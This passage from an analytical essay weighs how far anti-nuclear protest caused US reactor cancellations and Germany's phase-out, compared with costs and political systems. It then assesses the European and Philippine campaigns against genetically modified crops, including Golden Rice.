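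While the first reactor was still under construction, its owners expected it to cost $4.65 billion, and the final cost was about $1.9 billion higher. If the wait for a license caused the whole difference, opponents were responsible for a little under a third of the final cost, plus an unknown amount from the dispute over the tunnels. This crude estimate is probably too high, since construction had its own overruns. Most of the rise, from $450 million for one reactor to $4.65 billion, had other causes, including inflation, high interest rates and redesigns after Three Mile Island.

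### Shoreham

Long Island Lighting Company's Shoreham plant, in New York, is a much clearer victory for opponents. The company finished the 820-megawatt reactor and received a full-power license in April 1989, but shut the plant two months later and never restarted it. POWER attributes this to opposition from the state. Local and state officials had argued that people could not evacuate Long Island quickly enough in an accident. POWER puts the plant's cost at $6 billion, including decommissioning, against a first estimate of $75 million. That estimate is in 1960s dollars, so some of the difference is inflation.

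By 1989, the company had already spent the money to build Shoreham, so closing the plant saved none of it. High costs can explain why nobody wanted to build another plant like it, but not why the state opposed running it. Opponents of the Seabrook plant had much the same argument about evacuation and a similar chance to use it, but they only delayed the plant. Neither dispute had much to do with weapons.

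### Did reactors simply cost too much?

Many analysts think that high costs stopped reactor building, and would have even if nobody had protested. The case for this view is strong. In the 1960s, manufacturers sold the first reactors at a loss, at guaranteed prices, to attract other customers, and utilities rushed to buy them before anyone knew their real cost. By 1982, the Energy Information Administration expected new reactors to be clearly cheaper than coal plants in only two regions, New England and the South Atlantic. Two years later, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, described nuclear power as an option that no utility would seriously consider.

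Experience with a design did little to lower costs either. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues studied fifty years of American data in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (2020) and found that later plants of a given design cost more than the first. More than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors outside the reactor hardware. The cost of the containment building, the heavy shell around the reactor, more than doubled, mostly because workers got less done per hour on site. These findings don't fit a simple account in which protesters made reactors expensive, but they don't quite rule it out, because protests could have led to design changes, which make crews less efficient.

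Reactor projects also failed because of cost long after the mass protests had ended. In 2017, two South Carolina utilities abandoned a pair of partly built reactors at the V.C. Summer plant. The Congressional Research Service's *Rising Costs and Delays Doom New Nuclear Reactors in South Carolina* gives a projected cost of at least $17.9 billion, which one owner said was more than its customers could bear. According to Industrial Info Resources, delays had raised that owner's projected interest costs by 143 percent, even without protests like the Clamshell Alliance's.

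The main challenge to this view is cost data from other countries. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all those built worldwide. They used "overnight" costs, which exclude interest during construction. Costs rose much more slowly in many countries than in the United States and sometimes fell, so they concluded that nuclear technology does not inherently become more expensive. If they are right, conditions in the United States made reactors costly, and regulation and opposition may have contributed.

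Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objected that overnight costs leave out interest and that the original paper used data selectively, for example by ignoring problems with the French figures. The first objection is serious, since a slow project can look reasonable on overnight costs and still ruin its owner, but it matters less for the American case, where most of the real cost increase was in overnight costs. The second is harder to dismiss, because the paper's claim depends heavily on comparisons with other countries.

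In the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, Nordhaus wrote that delays and costs soared after Three Mile Island and that the United States stopped building nuclear plants as a result. The accident made plants under construction more expensive, but it can't have caused the end of new orders, because utilities had ordered only 13 reactors in the four years before it.

### Studies of protest itself

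Few researchers have tested the effect of opposition directly. The best evidence that local opposition mattered comes from Berndt and Aldrich's *Power to the People or Regulatory Ratcheting?* (2014), which compared more than 210 places where utilities had planned or built reactors between 1954 and 1996. It found that regulation, collective action and features of the reactor itself best predicted whether a project succeeded. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) also supports this conclusion. It found that local political conditions in the United States were correlated with the cost and construction time of nuclear plants but not of coal plants.

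These studies explain why some projects did worse than others, but not why nearly all of them were in trouble after 1974. Organized communities might have ended projects that were already weak, or utilities might have spent less effort defending plants they no longer needed.

Giugni (2007), in *Useless Protest?*, examined the ecology, antinuclear and peace movements in the United States from 1977 to 1995. Protest alone had little if any effect on policy. It seemed to have an effect only when a movement also had political allies and favorable public opinion, which fits Shoreham quite well. But the data begin two years after reactor orders collapsed, so the study can't show whether protest contributed to the collapse, which was the most important change. The effects of protest are also hard to isolate because whatever provokes a protest often changes policy in other ways too, as a review of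 Giugni's book *Social Protest and Policy Change* points out. Three Mile Island, for example, drew crowds to Washington and also led regulators to write new rules, and each would have happened without the other.

### How much to credit to protest, and to the link with weapons

Protest had little to do with the collapse of orders in 1975. It had more to do with the later cancellations, but probably wasn't the main cause. The notes in the 1983 list of 100 canceled reactors mention local opposition, environmental disputes, consumer groups, state refusals or a restrictive California law for only 14. Even that count overstates the role of protest, because the states that refused plants gave reasons such as low demand, a preference for coal or doubts about a partner's commitment. The utility at Montague, where Sam Lovejoy had knocked down the weather tower, canceled both its reactors in 1980, citing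 lower demand and lack of money.

Opponents' indirect influence was larger, though nobody has measured it. They pushed for some of the safety rules that made reactors more expensive, and utilities mentioned regulation in 38 of the cancellations, although never as the only reason. Opposition may also partly explain why building did not resume. In 1989, when the industry had finished most of the plants it would ever finish, Congress's auditing agency named both higher costs and strong public opposition as obstacles to building a new one (GAO 1989).

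The effect of joining the campaign against reactors to the campaign against weapons is even harder to find. By the time Mobilization for Survival formed in April 1977, utilities had already canceled about 30 reactors and were ordering only a handful a year. The most damaging arguments against particular plants were about warm-water discharge, electricity bills and evacuation routes. Combining the campaigns may have added some marchers and public distrust, but a local group with a lawyer could delay a plant without either.

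Weapons did contribute to that distrust in another way, because the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) made bombs, promoted reactors and regulated their safety, and it usually put safety last. According to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, this gradually damaged the AEC's credibility on safety. But the problem came from how the government had organized the program, and reactor opponents could object to it whether or not they wanted disarmament.

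California is the one place where concern about weapons may have helped stop power plants. The state's 1976 law banned new reactors until the federal government had settled what to do about reprocessing and nuclear waste. President Carter presumably made that condition harder to meet in 1977, when he put off commercial reprocessing out of concern about weapons. The law contributed to the cancellation of four planned reactors, at Sundesert and Stanislaus. Mobilization for Survival was founded in the same month that Carter made his decision, so it can't have had much influence on him.

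## Nuclear opposition in West Germany, France and Sweden and its later costs

American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the large protests began, so it is hard to tell what opponents achieved there. Germany is a better test. Opponents blocked several projects and founded a party that later shared power, and the last reactors closed in April 2023. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the electricity lost in the 2011 closures, and economists estimate that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. France built roughly what it had planned, and Sweden voted to give up nuclear power but later reversed that decision.

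### Kitschelt's comparison

The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) compared the anti-nuclear movements of the United States, West Germany, France and Sweden. The movements made similar arguments and attracted similar people, so he looked to the political systems to explain why the movements' results differed. He asked how easily outsiders could get a demand considered and how well each government could carry out its chosen policies.

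The political systems of Sweden and the United States were open to outsiders, and activists there mostly lobbied, sued and campaigned for votes. Those of France and West Germany were more closed, and activists there turned more often to occupations and clashes with the police. Whether activists changed policy depended more on the government's strength. The French government was strong enough to ignore its opponents, and the Swedish government was strong enough to act on their demands. In the United States and West Germany, several authorities could hold up a decision, so neither side won quickly and plants were delayed by years.

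The delays below come from Kitschelt, and the French and West German shares of electricity come from Koopmans and Duyvendak's *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* (1995).

| Country | Open to outsiders | Able to carry out policy | Average plant delay by 1984 | Reactor outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Weakly | 86 months | 259 ordered, 124 canceled |
| West Germany | No | Weakly | 56 months | 34% of electricity in 1988, against 47% planned in 1974 |
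| Sweden | Yes | Strongly | 26 months | 12 completed, 6 since closed |
| France | No | Strongly | 16 months | 70% of electricity in 1988, against 68% planned in 1974 |

Kitschelt had only one country for each combination, so any other difference between the countries might explain the pattern. His classifications are also open to dispute. Kriesi, in *The Political Opportunity Structure of New Social Movements*, considers West Germany fairly open because of its federal states and strong courts, and Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* describes ecologists there using both to delay reactors. Boyle's *Political Frames and Legal Activity* (1998) found considerable litigation in France, where Kitschelt's theory predicted little. Hilson, in *Critiquing Kitschelt*, thinks this error invalidates the whole framework. That seems too strong, since the French lawsuits did not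 stop the building program.

In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb studied 18 countries and concluded that earlier researchers had overstated the role of political systems by leaving out public opinion and disagreement among politicians. The movement's demands also mattered. Kolb expected opponents to do better in countries such as Denmark and Ireland, where they only had to prevent a first reactor, than in countries where the industry had already spent a great deal.

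### How the Greens joined the two causes

In 1975 protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, a West German village near the French border. French activists, who had more experience at the time, came to help. The utility never built the plant, and the victory encouraged opponents elsewhere in the country.

In December 1979, NATO decided to station new American medium-range missiles in West Germany and other European countries. A month later, activists from the campaigns against reactors, the peace movement and other causes founded the Green party, which opposed both nuclear power and nuclear weapons. The party joined these movements together, as Mobilization for Survival had tried to do in the United States, and also ran candidates for office. Kriesi counts lasting Green parties as a change in the political system itself, a kind of success that Kitschelt had distinguished from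 winning on policy.

The Greens entered the national parliament in March 1983 with 5.6 percent of the vote. Hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated against the missiles that October, but parliament approved their deployment in November. The missiles were removed only after the INF Treaty of 1987.

The fight over reactors went better. The Chernobyl reactor in the Soviet Union exploded in April 1986 and spread radiation across much of Europe, but of the four countries that Koopmans and Duyvendak examined (West Germany, France, Switzerland and the Netherlands), only West Germany had a very large rise in protest. Activists there were already campaigning against a plant at Wackersdorf, in Bavaria, that would have reprocessed spent reactor fuel, and 80,000 people had demonstrated at Wackersdorf less than a month before the explosion. That autumn the Social Democrats, one of the two largest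 parties, called for an end to nuclear power within ten years. The utilities gave up on Wackersdorf in 1989. Reprocessing was the part of the industry most clearly linked to weapons, so this was probably the campaign in which opposition to nuclear power and opposition to nuclear weapons fitted together best.

In 1998 the Social Democrats and Greens formed a national government. They banned new reactors and negotiated a phase-out that would have ended around 2022. They did much less about weapons, and American nuclear bombs are still in Germany. The Green foreign minister, Joschka Fischer, suggested that NATO give up the option of using nuclear weapons first, but the allies rejected the idea. In 1999 Fischer supported NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, and after 2022 the Greens were among the strongest supporters of sending arms to Ukraine.

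The party therefore won on reactors and mostly gave up on disarmament. The German government could close reactors by bargaining with its own utilities, but removing the bombs would have meant a dispute with its allies. A movement that combines causes may tend to win whichever of its demands is easiest, even if another matters more.

### From Fukushima to 2023

Angela Merkel's center-right coalition, which took office in 2009, extended the reactors' lives into the 2030s. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan. About 250,000 Germans protested over the following weeks. The government took eight older reactors offline, and by May it had decided to close those permanently and the other nine by the end of 2022.

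After Russia invaded Ukraine and cut gas supplies, the government, which again included the Greens, kept the last three reactors running past the deadline, until April 15, 2023. In a 2015 survey, more than 81 percent of Germans supported the phase-out. By April 2023, a majority told pollsters that closing the last plants was a mistake.

### France and Sweden

France had the strongest anti-nuclear movement in Europe in the late 1970s. In 1978 slightly more French people considered the risks of nuclear power unacceptable than considered nuclear power worthwhile. After the Socialists took office in 1981 and continued the building program, the movement almost disappeared. By 1987 France was the only one of eight Western European countries with a majority in favor of nuclear power. Koopmans and Duyvendak conclude that public opinion followed policy, because people who cannot change something tend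 to stop seeing it as a problem. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy* also finds that neither critical public opinion nor large protests are enough to change policy.

The French program has also had problems. In 2022 corrosion and maintenance closed about half the reactors for part of the year, and France imported more electricity than it exported. Its newest reactor began supplying power in December 2024, twelve years late, though protest contributed little to the delay. But in 2023 parliament dropped a target to cut the nuclear share of electricity to 50 percent, and the government wants at least six more reactors.

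In Sweden, opponents worked mainly through local councils and political parties. Towns could refuse a reactor, and enough did so that parliament postponed the program in 1973, according to *Peoples' movements and protests*, a history of popular movements. In March 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island accident, Sweden held an advisory referendum with three options, all of which would have eventually ended nuclear power. The option to close the reactors within ten years won 38.7 percent of the vote, and the two options to finish the program and then phase it out slowly won 58 percent together.

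Sweden's parliament set 2010 as the end date for nuclear power, while the country doubled its working reactors from six to twelve. Parliament abandoned the date in 1997 and in 2010 allowed utilities to replace old reactors. Six reactors closed between 1999 and 2020, the last four mainly because their owners were losing money on them. In 2023 parliament changed its goal from fully renewable to fully fossil-free electricity, so nuclear power now counts, and in 2025 it approved state loans and price guarantees for new plants.

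### What replaced the German reactors

In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) estimated the costs of closing the ten reactors that Germany shut between 2011 and 2017. Using hourly data on demand, weather, fuel prices and production, they trained a machine learning model to predict how much electricity each German power plant would produce with and without the closures. Comparing the two predictions, they found that coal plants made up most of the shortfall, along with imports.

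They estimated that the phase-out cost about $12 billion a year, with over 70 percent of this coming from deaths caused by local air pollution from the extra burning. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* puts the pollution cost at $8.7 billion, or almost $8 million per death. A lower value per death would give a much smaller total for the same number of deaths.

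Jarvis and colleagues lowered their estimate to €3 billion to €8 billion a year in a 2022 revision. They still concluded that the closures could be justified only by greatly overestimating the risk or cost of an accident. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a newer preprint that also uses hourly data, likewise found that the closures caused avoidable carbon emissions.

The comparison's weakest assumption is probably that Germany would have built just as much wind and solar power without the phase-out. Renewable capacity more than doubled between 2010 and 2017, and the government that planned the original phase-out also introduced generous payments for renewable power. If the planned loss of the reactors sped up this construction, the true cost of the phase-out was lower. One could also blame the decision to keep coal plants open, since Germany could have closed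 them first. But this doesn't justify the phase-out, because Germany used much of its limited clean electricity to replace nuclear power, which was also clean.

### What the missing reactors might have replaced

In the preliminary paper *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) attempted a much larger estimate. They compared growth in the number of reactors in 34 countries before and after Chernobyl and found that the average country added 0.301 fewer reactors a year afterward. Multiplying this by 34 countries and 38 years gives 389 fewer reactors.

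They estimated the value of each unbuilt plant using satellite measurements of haze from 2001 to 2020. When a nuclear plant opened, haze over the nearest city fell by about a fifth. This assumes that the plant displaced coal or other fossil fuels, as it generally would have. They used the drop in haze to estimate the drop in fine particles and the resulting gain in life expectancy, and concluded that each plant would have saved 816,058 years of life. By this estimate, the world had lost about 318 million years of life, including 141 million in the United States.

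They warn readers not to take the figure literally, and there are good reasons not to:

- It assumes that reactor building would have continued at its earlier pace if Chernobyl had not happened. But American utilities had ordered no reactors since 1978, and the ones that opened in the 1980s were older orders. Chernobyl can't have prevented most of the 173 American reactors in the estimate.
- The haze figure is per plant, and many plants have several reactors. If the average plant had two, the total would be about 159 million.
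- The estimate leaves out the benefit of avoiding accidents, because meltdowns are too rare to measure.

Other researchers doubt that fear of accidents was the main obstacle. Brutschin, Cherp and Jewell (2021), in *Failing the formative phase*, attribute the limited spread of nuclear power to the limits of national markets, and Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* treats the accident as one factor among several. The total of 318 million is therefore nearly useless as a measure of the protesters' effect. Still, air pollution from coal kills a great many people, so even a small share of the reactors that were never built would have saved many lives.

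The paper's evidence on politics is better. Campaign donations from American fossil fuel companies rose by about 40 percent relative to those from other companies in the election cycle of the accident, although the result is only marginally significant. British members of parliament sponsored by mining unions began to make many more speeches against nuclear power than their colleagues did. They did not make more speeches about nuclear weapons, which suggests that the unions were protecting coal. That would make them what Bruce Yandle called "bootleggers", groups that support a regulation because they profit from it.

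### Which environmental groups changed their position

Climate change gave environmentalists a strong reason to reconsider nuclear power, because reactors emit almost no carbon while running, and some changed their positions. In 2018 the Union of Concerned Scientists, which had fought reactor permits in the 1970s, recommended financial support for existing American plants that met safety standards and would otherwise close early. Finland's Green party had left two governments over permits for new reactors, but in 2022 it voted to support nuclear power.

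Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth, the Sierra Club and the German Greens continued to oppose nuclear power. In 2023 Greenpeace went to court to stop the European Union from classifying it as a sustainable investment. The groups were still concerned about waste and accidents, but they now put more weight on an argument that had become stronger since the 1970s, that new reactors are slow and expensive to build, so the same money would cut emissions faster if spent on wind and solar power.

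Cost is a good reason to oppose building new reactors, but it doesn't apply to reactors that already work. How a group treats existing plants is therefore a fairly good test of whether it is following its stated reasons. The Union of Concerned Scientists passes this test and the German Greens mostly fail it, although the Greens could point out that the last three reactors were overdue for a full safety review and that their owners had planned for years to close them.

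Several things probably kept these groups from changing their position. Many of their members had joined to fight reactors, and changing the policy would have meant telling them that their work had been a mistake. Success may also have made it harder to stop. Piazza and Perretti (2019) found that canceling an American reactor led to more anti-nuclear protest because the victory encouraged activists. The test ban treaty had the opposite effect on SANE. The difference may be that reactor opponents always had other reactors to oppose.

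Critics sometimes blame fossil fuel money for environmental groups' opposition to nuclear power. Makarin and colleagues mention that the head of the oil company Atlantic Richfield gave Friends of the Earth $200,000 in 1970, and that the Sierra Club took $25 million from an energy company between 2007 and 2010. But the Sierra Club had been lobbying against nuclear power since the mid-1970s, so the later gift can't explain its position.

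The disagreement continued at the fortieth anniversary of Chernobyl in April 2026. Some environmentalists repeated that closing every plant was the only sure way to prevent another disaster. The website of WePlanet, an environmental group that supports nuclear power, carried Anthropocene Institute's *What if Chernobyl had been a coal burning power plant* (2026), which estimates the pollution a coal plant of the same capacity would have produced if it had run since 1977. GZERO Media (2026) noted that worldwide nuclear capacity had kept growing after the accident, though more slowly. In Germany, Friedrich Merz's government, which took office in 2025, was friendlier to nuclear power than its predecessor, but the closed reactors were already being dismantled.

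### Being wrong and being unable to change

Someone could reasonably have opposed reactors in 1975 and still been wrong. The American agency that regulated reactors had also promoted them, the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima had not yet happened, and few people outside science had heard of global warming. If opposition in those years prevented reactors, the harm came from the coal that utilities burned instead, and changing position in 1995 would have undone little of it, because a new reactor takes many years to build. Most of the harm that Makarin and colleagues estimate is of this kind, to the extent that protest caused it at all.

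The German closures of 2011 were different because the reactors already existed and scientists by then understood both climate change and the harm from coal smoke. At €3 billion to €8 billion a year, the closures would have cost €21 billion to €56 billion over the seven years through 2017. This is a rough estimate of the cost of not changing position, most of which the government could have avoided by leaving the plants open.

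German policy changed twice in two years, toward nuclear power in 2010 and away from it in 2011, so it was not simply locked in. The anti-nuclear movement, however, had kept its demand for more than thirty years and was ready to hold mass protests within days of Fukushima. Sweden's opponents of nuclear power were no quicker to change their minds, but no party that depended on closing reactors was ever strong enough to enforce the 2010 deadline, and most of the reactors kept running while the rest of the country reconsidered.

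## The campaign against genetically modified crops

People opposed genetically modified (GM) crops for at least six reasons. European governments approved no new GM crops from late 1998 until 2004, and by about 2020 only 29 countries let farmers grow any commercially. The campaign also delayed crops that public institutes had developed for poor people, including a rice meant to prevent blindness. The best available estimates suggest that poor countries lost the most from the bans.

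### What the crops are and why people opposed them

A GM crop is a plant whose DNA scientists have altered in the laboratory, usually by adding a gene from another species. Farmers began planting the main GM crops (soybeans, maize, cotton and rapeseed) in 1996. Nearly all GM crops grown since then tolerate a herbicide, resist insects, or both. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive glyphosate, the weedkiller sold as Roundup, so a farmer can spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. Insect-resistant crops carry genes from a soil bacterium, *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), and make a toxin that kills the larvae of certain insects.

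Environmental groups, consumer organizations, small farmers, development charities and some churches opposed the crops. Most of their concerns had a remedy short of a ban:

| Concern | What could have met it |
|---|---|
| Food safety | Independent testing before sale |
| Ecology | Field trials, and rules that differ by trait |
| Corporate control of seed | Varieties that public institutes own and give away |
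| Small farmers' livelihoods | Cheap seed that farmers can save and replant |
| Consumer choice | Labels |
| Competition from imports | Tariffs or quotas |

Only people who thought genetic modification was wrong in itself needed a total ban. Everyone else could in principle have accepted some GM crops, though they would have disagreed about which ones.

### The European freeze

Genetically modified crops reached Europe at a bad time for the companies selling them. In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. American GM soybeans arrived that autumn mixed with ordinary ones, so shoppers couldn't avoid them.

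Hansen and Wingender (2022), in *National and global impacts of genetically modified crops*, cite the beef scandal as one reason Europeans reacted differently from Americans. They think Europe's slow approval process mattered just as much, because it gave campaigners time to organize. Something similar happened in Latin America. Bolivia and Colombia allowed risk assessments and field trials at the same time, and approved GM crops before European opposition reached them. Peru required the two steps to be done one after the other, and the attempt to introduce the crops there failed.

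Under European law, a company applied for approval of a GM crop in one country, and other EU governments could delay the application by objecting. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the European Union had rules for labeling GM food and tracing it from farm to shop. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the freeze had caused undue delay. The freeze had already ended in May 2004, when the European Commission approved a GM sweet corn for import, a month after the labeling rules took effect.

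European farmers gained little from the end of the freeze. The only GM crop they grow in any quantity, mostly in Spain, is an insect-resistant maize that the EU had already approved in 1998. *‘Robust’ evidence for GM crop benefits, says meta-analysis* (BakeryandSnacks, November 2014) mentioned that lawmakers had cleared the way for countries to ban crops the EU had approved. The law followed in 2015, and 17 countries and parts of two others soon used it. Governments could cite farm policy or land use without having to show that a crop was dangerous. This suited a coalition whose members opposed GM crops for different reasons, since almost any of those reasons could support a ban.

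Supermarkets acted against GM ingredients faster than governments did. The British frozen-food chain Iceland removed them from its own products in 1998, and Britain's largest chains had done the same by the end of 1999. GM soy flour saved shoppers almost nothing, so supermarkets had little reason to risk losing many customers by defending it.

The campaign did much less to keep GM crops out of the European food supply. Hansen and Wingender count 42 countries that allow GM imports but not cultivation, and find that farmers in GM-growing countries export much of their extra output to such places. European farmers feed imported GM soybeans to their animals, and EU law doesn't require a label on the meat or milk. People who wanted GM crops out of the countryside therefore got much more of what they wanted than people who wanted to avoid eating anything connected with them.

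### How export markets spread the effect

Concern about losing European buyers discouraged the use of GM crops in countries that export to Europe. Mexico allowed GM soybeans in 2012 but withdrew permission almost immediately because honey producers feared for their sales to the EU. Many African governments ban GM crops partly to protect exports to Europe. During a food shortage in 2002, Zambia refused American maize because some of it was GM, citing health and the risk that farmers would plant the grain and lose European customers. Rice exporters in Thailand and Vietnam promised in 2006 to stay GM-free after traces of an unapproved American variety turned up in shipments to Europe.

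These countries also had domestic opponents of the crops, so European demand can't explain every ban. But a European preference African farmers had no part in forming still harmed them, and they had more to gain from the crops than Europeans did.

### Evidence on benefits and harms

Klümper and Qaim (2014), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops*, combined 147 studies of soybeans, maize and cotton, mostly from farm surveys. They averaged the percentage differences between GM and ordinary versions of each crop:

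| Outcome | All GM crops | Insect-resistant | Herbicide-tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | +22% | +25% | +9% |
| Pesticide quantity | −37% | −42% | +2% (not significant) |
| Farmer's profit | +68% | +69% | +64% (not significant) |

The profit figures account for the higher price of GM seed. Yield gains were 14 percentage points larger in developing countries, where pests do more damage. The ecological case against GM crops was much weaker for insect-resistant crops than for herbicide-tolerant ones, which didn't reduce spraying on average.

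Jack Heinemann, a geneticist in New Zealand, replied in *Correlation is not causation* (2014) that the analysis confuses the effect of the gene with the effect of the farmer who planted it. He argued that the first farmers to buy GM seed tended to be richer and to have better irrigation, and that the seed also came from the best recent conventional breeding. One study he cited attributed more than half of the yield gain in typical comparisons of Bt cotton to this kind of selection. He checked 49 of the 147 studies. Almost all of these came from India, South Africa or the United States, about 60% covered a single season, and most predated the spread of resistant weeds and pests.

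Klümper and Qaim had anticipated some of these objections. They found that studies that adjusted for other inputs reported larger yield gains, and that gains in industry-funded studies did not differ significantly from those in other studies. Kathage (2014) pointed out that they had also checked whether a few heavily reused datasets drove the results. But adjusting for fertilizer doesn't adjust for a farmer's skill, so Heinemann's main objection probably holds for many of the studies. The averages are likely too high, though it's unclear by how much.

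Hansen and Wingender avoided much of this problem by comparing whole countries, using a method called triple differences. Suppose cotton yields rise 40% in a country that approves GM cotton, while yields of wheat, which has no GM variety, rise 15%. Cotton has gained 25 percentage points on wheat. If cotton gains only 5 points on wheat in a country that bans GM crops, the estimated effect of approval is the difference, 20 points. The method cancels out anything that helps all of a country's crops, such as good weather, and anything that helps cotton everywhere.

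They applied this to 120 countries and 60 field crops from 1986 to 2019. Yields rose most for cotton, and rose more in poor countries with little frost. They found no effect on maize or soybean yields in countries as rich and cool as the United States. The University of Canterbury's *Sustainability and innovation*, which defends Heinemann's work, also reports no yield benefit in developed countries, so the two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests.

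Hansen and Wingender estimate that GM crops added $39 billion to the value of world farm output in 2019 and saved an area of cropland the size of Spain. They estimate that without any bans the gain would have been $69 billion larger, with African countries benefiting most. The second figure is less certain because it projects results from countries that approved the crops onto countries that did not. For example, it implies that India's maize yields could rise by as much as 64%. It also values the extra harvest at existing prices, which would probably fall. Still, even if the additional gain were half that size, the campaign would have imposed a large loss on poor countries. Brookes (2026), of the consultancy PG Economics, estimates in *Genetically modified (GM) crop use 1996–2024* that the crops have added $385 billion to farm income since 1996, about half of it in developing countries.

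Researchers have found little evidence of the harms that campaigners feared most. Science academies in many countries have judged the approved crops safe to eat. According to *Biosafety Regulatory Reviews and Leeway to Operate*, a 2016 review by the US National Academies found little evidence linking the crops to environmental or agronomic problems. Herbicide-tolerant crops are the main exception. Spraying the same fields with one weedkiller for years favors weeds that survive it, so farmers have to use more chemicals or different ones. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, although American and European regulators disagree.

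Supporters have overstated some benefits too. There is little direct evidence that GM crops reduce poisoning among farmers, though spraying less insecticide should have that effect. In *What are the non-food impacts of GM crop cultivation on farmers' health?*, Racovita, Obonyo and colleagues (2015) searched 4,870 records and found only nine original studies on the subject. They called any correlation in them "circumstantial at best".

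### Golden Rice

White rice contains no vitamin A, and many poor children in Asia eat little else. The World Health Organization has long estimated that vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that half of them die within a year of going blind. In 2000 Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer, who worked at universities in Switzerland and Germany, reported that they had made rice that produces beta-carotene, which turns the grain yellow and which the body converts into vitamin A. Syngenta held the commercial rights, but farmers in poor countries who earned less than $10,000 a year were to get the trait free and could replant their own seed. The rice therefore met the objection to corporate control about as well as any GM crop was likely to.

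Greenpeace and its allies opposed Golden Rice, saying that a varied diet would be a better solution to vitamin A deficiency and that the industry was using the rice to win acceptance for other GM crops. In 2001 Greenpeace calculated that an adult would have to eat about nine kilograms of cooked rice a day to get enough vitamin A, which was a fair criticism of the first version. In 2005 Syngenta's scientists produced a version with up to 23 times as much beta-carotene, but Greenpeace remained opposed.

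The Philippines was the first country to approve Golden Rice for planting. PhilRice, the government's rice institute, received the permit in July 2021 (PhilRice, 2024). In October 2022, Greenpeace and MASIPAG, a Philippine network of farmers and scientists, asked the Supreme Court to stop Golden Rice and an insect-resistant eggplant from the University of the Philippines. In April 2023, the Court issued a writ of kalikasan, a remedy that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment (Servallos, 2023, *SC issues writ vs GMO golden rice, eggplant*).

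On April 17, 2024, the Court of Appeals revoked both permits. Pulta (2024) reports in *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant* that the judges relied on the precautionary principle because there was no "full scientific certainty" about the crops' effects, good or bad. No new crop could meet that standard if a court applied it literally. ISAAA's *PhilRice Calls for Reversal of Court Decision on Golden Rice* notes that food regulators in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had cleared the rice, though they had assessed its safety as food, not its effects on Philippine fields.

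PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reported in December that the court was still reviewing the case and that the ban remained in force.

### What the delay cost

In the best-known estimate, published in 2014, the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life since 2002 because it did not have Golden Rice. They inferred from the benefits India had forgone that its government had acted as if approval carried hidden costs of at least $199 million a year. They attributed much of that amount to the strength of the opposition.

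The calculation assumes that the rice was ready in 2002. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that it was not, and that breeders were still struggling to put the trait into varieties that farmers wanted. In field trials reported in 2014, Golden Rice yielded less than comparable local varieties. Campaigners did cause some delay, and protesters tore up a Philippine trial plot in August 2013. But the 1.4 million figure measures what the rice might have achieved if it had worked from the start and people had eaten it, and the campaign is responsible for only an unknown part of that. The figure also covers India, where no finished variety was waiting for approval.

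The delay after April 2024 is much easier to attribute to opponents, because the rice had its permit and farmers had begun planting it when the opponents' lawsuit stopped them. The number of children affected would still depend on how many families chose to eat yellow rice. The country's national science academy, NAST PHL, complained in *766 more national scientists academicians and top scientists signed* (2024) that the ruling "unnecessarily delays its overdue innovations".

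### The exceptions nobody made

Opponents had targeted public research as well as company products from early on. In June 1999 the French sheep farmer José Bové, who also campaigned against American trade policy, helped destroy GM rice at CIRAD, a public institute in Montpellier that does research for tropical countries.

Greenpeace welcomed the Philippine ruling, citing a duty to serve Filipinos rather than agrochemical companies, though a note to its statement says that PhilRice is a government agency. The Court of Appeals had at first also frozen all applications for GM crops, but an amended decision in August 2024 limited the ban to Golden Rice and the eggplant, according to the Inquirer. The campaign, which was partly against corporate seed, thus stopped two crops from public institutions. Philippine farmers kept growing GM corn, which mostly comes from multinational seed companies,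 and its area reached 741,000 hectares by February 2025.

It happened again in 2026, after the government approved a GM rice for planting in April. PhilRice and the International Rice Research Institute, a nonprofit, had developed the rice with extra iron and zinc for young children and pregnant women. In Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026), a MASIPAG officer warned that such crops would replace traditional seeds with corporate-owned ones.

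The coalition had several reasons for making no exceptions. Safety and ecological objections don't depend on who owns a seed, so Greenpeace could not have exempted Golden Rice without weakening its case against Monsanto's maize. The line between public and corporate crops is also less clear than supporters suggest. Syngenta improved Golden Rice, and the industry has treated the public crops as part of its own cause. *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026), published by the pro-biotechnology group ISAAA, describes a two-day event that ISAAA and the industry association CropLife Philippines ran for Philippine judges, including Supreme Court representatives, with a visit to a seed plant. A farmer who distrusted the companies could reasonably find such an event alarming.

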